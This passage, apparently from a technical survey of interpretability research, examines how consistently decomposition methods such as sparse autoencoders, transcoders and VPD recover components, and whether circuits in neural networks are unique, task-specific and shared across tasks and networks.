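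Agreement fell when the dictionary was larger or more features could be active, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK autoencoders. Earlier studies had found over 90% agreement in GPT-2 using smaller ReLU dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose also warn that dictionaries trained from the same random seed, as all those in the public Gemma Scope collection were, may look alike partly because they started alike.

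High agreement doesn't prove that the components are right. SVD returns a+b and a−b for the example matrix every time, even if someone built the matrix from a and b. The TopK autoencoders that had lower agreement on real activations were the best at recovering planted features.

VPD, the method that learns weight components under adversarial removal, agreed only partly between seeds. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives the average similarity between each part and its best match in another run:

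| Parts compared | Similarity | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| VPD read directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Whole VPD components | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on final predictions | 0.44 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on final predictions | 0.35 | – |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on layer outputs | 0.61 | – |

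All the VPD figures are far above chance, but an average of 0.5 could mean that every direction has a mediocre match, or that half have matches of 0.87 while the other half are at the chance level of 0.13. Paulo and Belrose found two such groups for autoencoders, so it would be useful to see the full distribution for VPD.

The training objective seems to affect agreement between seeds more than the kind of component does. Transcoders agreed much more when they had to reproduce each layer's output than when they only had to preserve the final predictions, an objective that constrains the earlier layers less. VPD's developers aren't sure how much weight to give to agreement between seeds. They suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions rather than a single correct one.

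Low agreement between runs also weakens one of their arguments that VPD avoids feature splitting. They matched write directions between decompositions of different sizes, using a threshold of 0.5. In a transcoder with 4,000 features, 57% of the features had more than one match in a transcoder with 32,000. Only 2.7% of the components in a half-size VPD run had more than one match in a run eight times larger. But components in different VPD runs often have no close match, which also lowers the share with more than one. The stable number of components in use is better evidence against splitting.

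### Removing components on new inputs

If a researcher tests components on the same inputs used to select them, some will pass by luck. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (May 2026), Li and Subramani used 1,000 examples of each task to find circuits and 200 others to test them. For each example, they used gradients to estimate how important each part of the model was, then kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit as the parts kept for at least half of the examples.

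Removing any large part of a model does some damage, so they also removed a random set with the same number of parts of each type. Their measure of necessity is

(accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy.

Suppose the original accuracy is 90%, and it falls to 70% when the random set is removed and 30% when the circuit is removed. The necessity is (70 − 30)/90 ≈ 0.44. If accuracy fell to 30% in both cases, the necessity would be zero despite the large drop.

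A further check is to remove the circuit and test other tasks, because a component that every task needs can have high necessity even if it doesn't help explain how the model performs one particular task. Li and Subramani call a circuit specific if removing it damages its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does.

### When several circuits pass

Even when a circuit passes these tests, other circuits may pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could detect each case where only one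 input is true and combine the results.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical steps. They also looked for neurons that represented the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with ones from another input and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

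The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced this number, up to about four functions, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts overstate the problem for some purposes. A circuit can pass even if it includes unnecessary neurons, so many of the 85 may be variants of one another. The tasks also have only four combinations of true and false inputs, which makes them easy to explain in many ways. But Méloux and colleagues say that choosing the simplest circuit didn't leave a unique answer. They suggest either accepting any explanation that predicts and controls behaviour well enough, or adding stricter requirements, such as accounting for the parts that a circuit leaves out. VPD's masks are one such requirement, but its results differ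 between seeds, which suggests that the masks don't ensure a unique explanation.

Similar ambiguity occurs in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Given a sequence like "A B C D … A B C", the model has to predict "D". They extracted separate circuits for common and rare words and repeated each extraction three times, which gave 75 circuits.

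The circuits for different word-frequency ranges had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found only for one range also helped with the others, which is evidence against specialisation. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between ranges also worked. Repeated extractions for the same range differed too, which suggests that the algorithm finds one of many nearly equivalent circuits each time.

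To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six models, direct removal of parts confirmed that the two rules used different groups, and the tests correctly reported different mechanisms. This makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing, but that result covers only connections between whole heads and neuron layers. Features inside those parts could still be specialised.

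The opposite mistake is also possible, because one circuit can contain two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

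| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| A mixture of both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Only 28% of the mixed circuit's connections appeared in both of the separate circuits, while 70% appeared in just one, although the circuit looks like a shared mechanism from its scores alone.

Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, such as sentences with two or three people. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. The typical overlap in connections was almost the same for pairs where both circuits worked on the other variant (0.54) as for pairs where only one did (0.55). Running each circuit on the other's inputs is therefore a better test of whether two circuits share a function than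 counting their common connections.

### The same parts in different tasks

The best-known evidence that components are reused across tasks comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023). It compares indirect object identification with a task in which GPT-2 Medium reads a list of coloured objects and must name the colour of one. The tasks use different words and grammar, but both require the model to choose one of several earlier tokens and copy it.

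Of the 32 attention heads that were important for either task, 25 were important for both. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of the same sizes would share about two. The tasks differed mainly in how the model selected what to copy. For names, inhibition heads steered the mover heads' attention away from the wrong words, while for colours, other heads supplied information about what to attend to. Blocking these other heads' attention to the question reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, close to guessing among three colours. Blocking randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

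Merullo and colleagues then adjusted four heads so that the colour circuit worked more like the name circuit. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the name circuit. This is much stronger evidence for a shared function than the overlap alone, although the model does not make this adjustment by itself.

Li and Subramani's study shows why the overlap needs a better baseline than random sets of heads. They tested six tasks on five models, treating either whole heads and neuron layers or individual neurons as the parts. Two different gradient methods produced the figures in each row:

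| Parts | Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra damage to a circuit's own task |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and neuron layers | 88.6% and 78.4% | 0.7 and 5.4 percentage points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% and 4.5% | 29.4 and 26.8 percentage points |

The extra damage is the fall in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit, minus the average fall from removing other tasks' circuits. Large parts recurred in nearly every example of a task, but they were almost as important for unrelated tasks. Neurons were much more specific to a task but rarely recurred from one example to the next. With the first method, the circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56 at the level of heads and neuron layers. Random circuits that each contained a tenth of the parts would have an overlap of about 0.05.

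In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were neuron layers and three were attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant tokens whatever the task was. Such parts are shared because they serve general functions that all tasks rely on. Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, so the large share of neuron layers here doesn't directly undermine their result. But some of their 25 shared heads may be important for many tasks, including ones that don't involve choosing and copying.

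Smaller parts didn't solve the problem. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Among circuits made of large parts, the one for addition was an exception. Removing the parts found only in that circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks.

Tasks can also look more alike than they are because their answers take the same form. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (October 2026) found that heads selected on a symbolic task also affected a version in ordinary language. Both tasks required a yes or no answer, so the heads could have been either combining evidence in both or producing the answer. Repeating the test with a different form of answer would help to separate these explanations.

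Li and Subramani didn't test weight components. Weight components might be small enough to be specific and general enough to recur, like the inhibition channel in *Talking Heads*, which carries positions in two tasks. To show that this holds more widely, researchers would have to find components on several tasks, remove them on new examples, and compare the damage across the tasks.

### The same parts in different networks

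High-low frequency detectors are an example of a function that recurs across separately trained networks. Factorising the weights of several image classifiers gives similar high- and low-frequency groups, so the networks share something about how they build the detectors as well as what the detectors respond to. They don't share a component in the strict sense, because a direction in one network's channels has no fixed counterpart in another's.

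In language models, Merullo and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit of GPT-2 small also appears in GPT-2 Medium. The recurrence is again at the level of function, with mostly the same roles in both circuits. However, one head in GPT-2 Medium specifically lowered the score of the repeated name, whereas similar heads in GPT-2 small attended to all the names.

Mathematical tasks allow a more exact comparison. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine the elements of finite groups, such as rotations or permutations. They proposed an algorithm based on representations, which assign a matrix ρ(g) to every group element g so that

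ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

A network can multiply the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) to get ρ(ab), then give each possible answer c the score trace(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), which is highest when c = ab. For addition on a clock with n hours, ρ(g) can be a rotation by 2πkg/n radians, and the score is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n). Any k that has no common factor with n gives the right answer.

Chughtai and colleagues found that networks consistently learned this kind of algorithm, but the representations they used, and the order in which they learned them, varied between runs. In the clock example, two networks could use the same formula with different values of k. Their weights would then contain different waves, so matching the components directly would suggest that the networks had little in common. Someone who knew the formula would recognise the components as one family, just as someone who allows for rotation can recognise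 a family of curve detectors.

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the weights of models with the same architecture share a subspace of only a few leading directions, regardless of the models' tasks or starting weights. The evidence comes from decomposing the weights of more than 1,200 models, including 500 vision transformers, 50 LLaMA models and 500 low-rank adapters for Mistral-7B.

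The 500 Mistral adapters are small sets of changes to the same base model, so they share its coordinates. Similar directions among them may come from that base rather than from a universal tendency of training. More generally, suppose each model's weights are the sum of a common starting point and an equally large random change. Factorising these weights without first subtracting their average gives one direction that accounts for about half of the total squared weights, even though the changes are random.

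Independently trained networks have no common coordinates by default, so if they shared a subspace, we would need to explain why training led to the same coordinates in each. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* found no such tendency in its small networks.

A convincing test would find the subspace using some models and measure how well it fits others that have no common ancestor, compared with a random subspace of the same size. It would also measure performance after removing everything outside the subspace, because directions that account for little of the weights can still affect the output. Even if the hypothesis passed, a shared subspace could contain different components in each model, as the plane of a and b does.

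### Recurring dynamics

In a recurrent network, which updates its state step by step, the recurring component may be a pattern of change over time. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained such networks to perform many related tasks, with an extra input that specified the task. They call a recurring pattern of activity that carries out a particular computation a "dynamical motif". An example is a ring attractor, a circle of states in which the network can remain. Each point can store an angle, such as the direction of a stimulus that has disappeared.

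The network reused the same ring attractor for tasks that required it to remember an angle. Other motifs included rotations and decision boundaries. When the units could only have positive activity, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and removing a cluster impaired particular computations. This is evidence that tasks within one network share units as well as function.

Factorising the recurrent weights alone could miss such a motif, because the dynamics also depend on the input. Consider a single unit that updates its state by the rule

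h ← tanh(2h + c),

where c is a constant input for the current task. If c is 0, the unit settles near 0.96 or −0.96, depending on the sign of its starting value, so it can remember one bit. If c is 2, it always settles near 1 and forgets where it started. The weight is 2 in both cases, but only one task has a memory. A researcher therefore has to look for stable states separately for each task's input, and then check whether they change smoothly into each other as the input changes.

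Driscoll and colleagues also tested whether motifs help networks learn new tasks. After initial training, the networks learned further tasks quickly by reconfiguring motifs they already had. Speed alone would be weak evidence for reuse, since earlier training can help in other ways, such as by giving the weights a suitable scale. A more informative test would compare networks whose earlier tasks required the relevant motif with networks trained for just as long on tasks that didn't.
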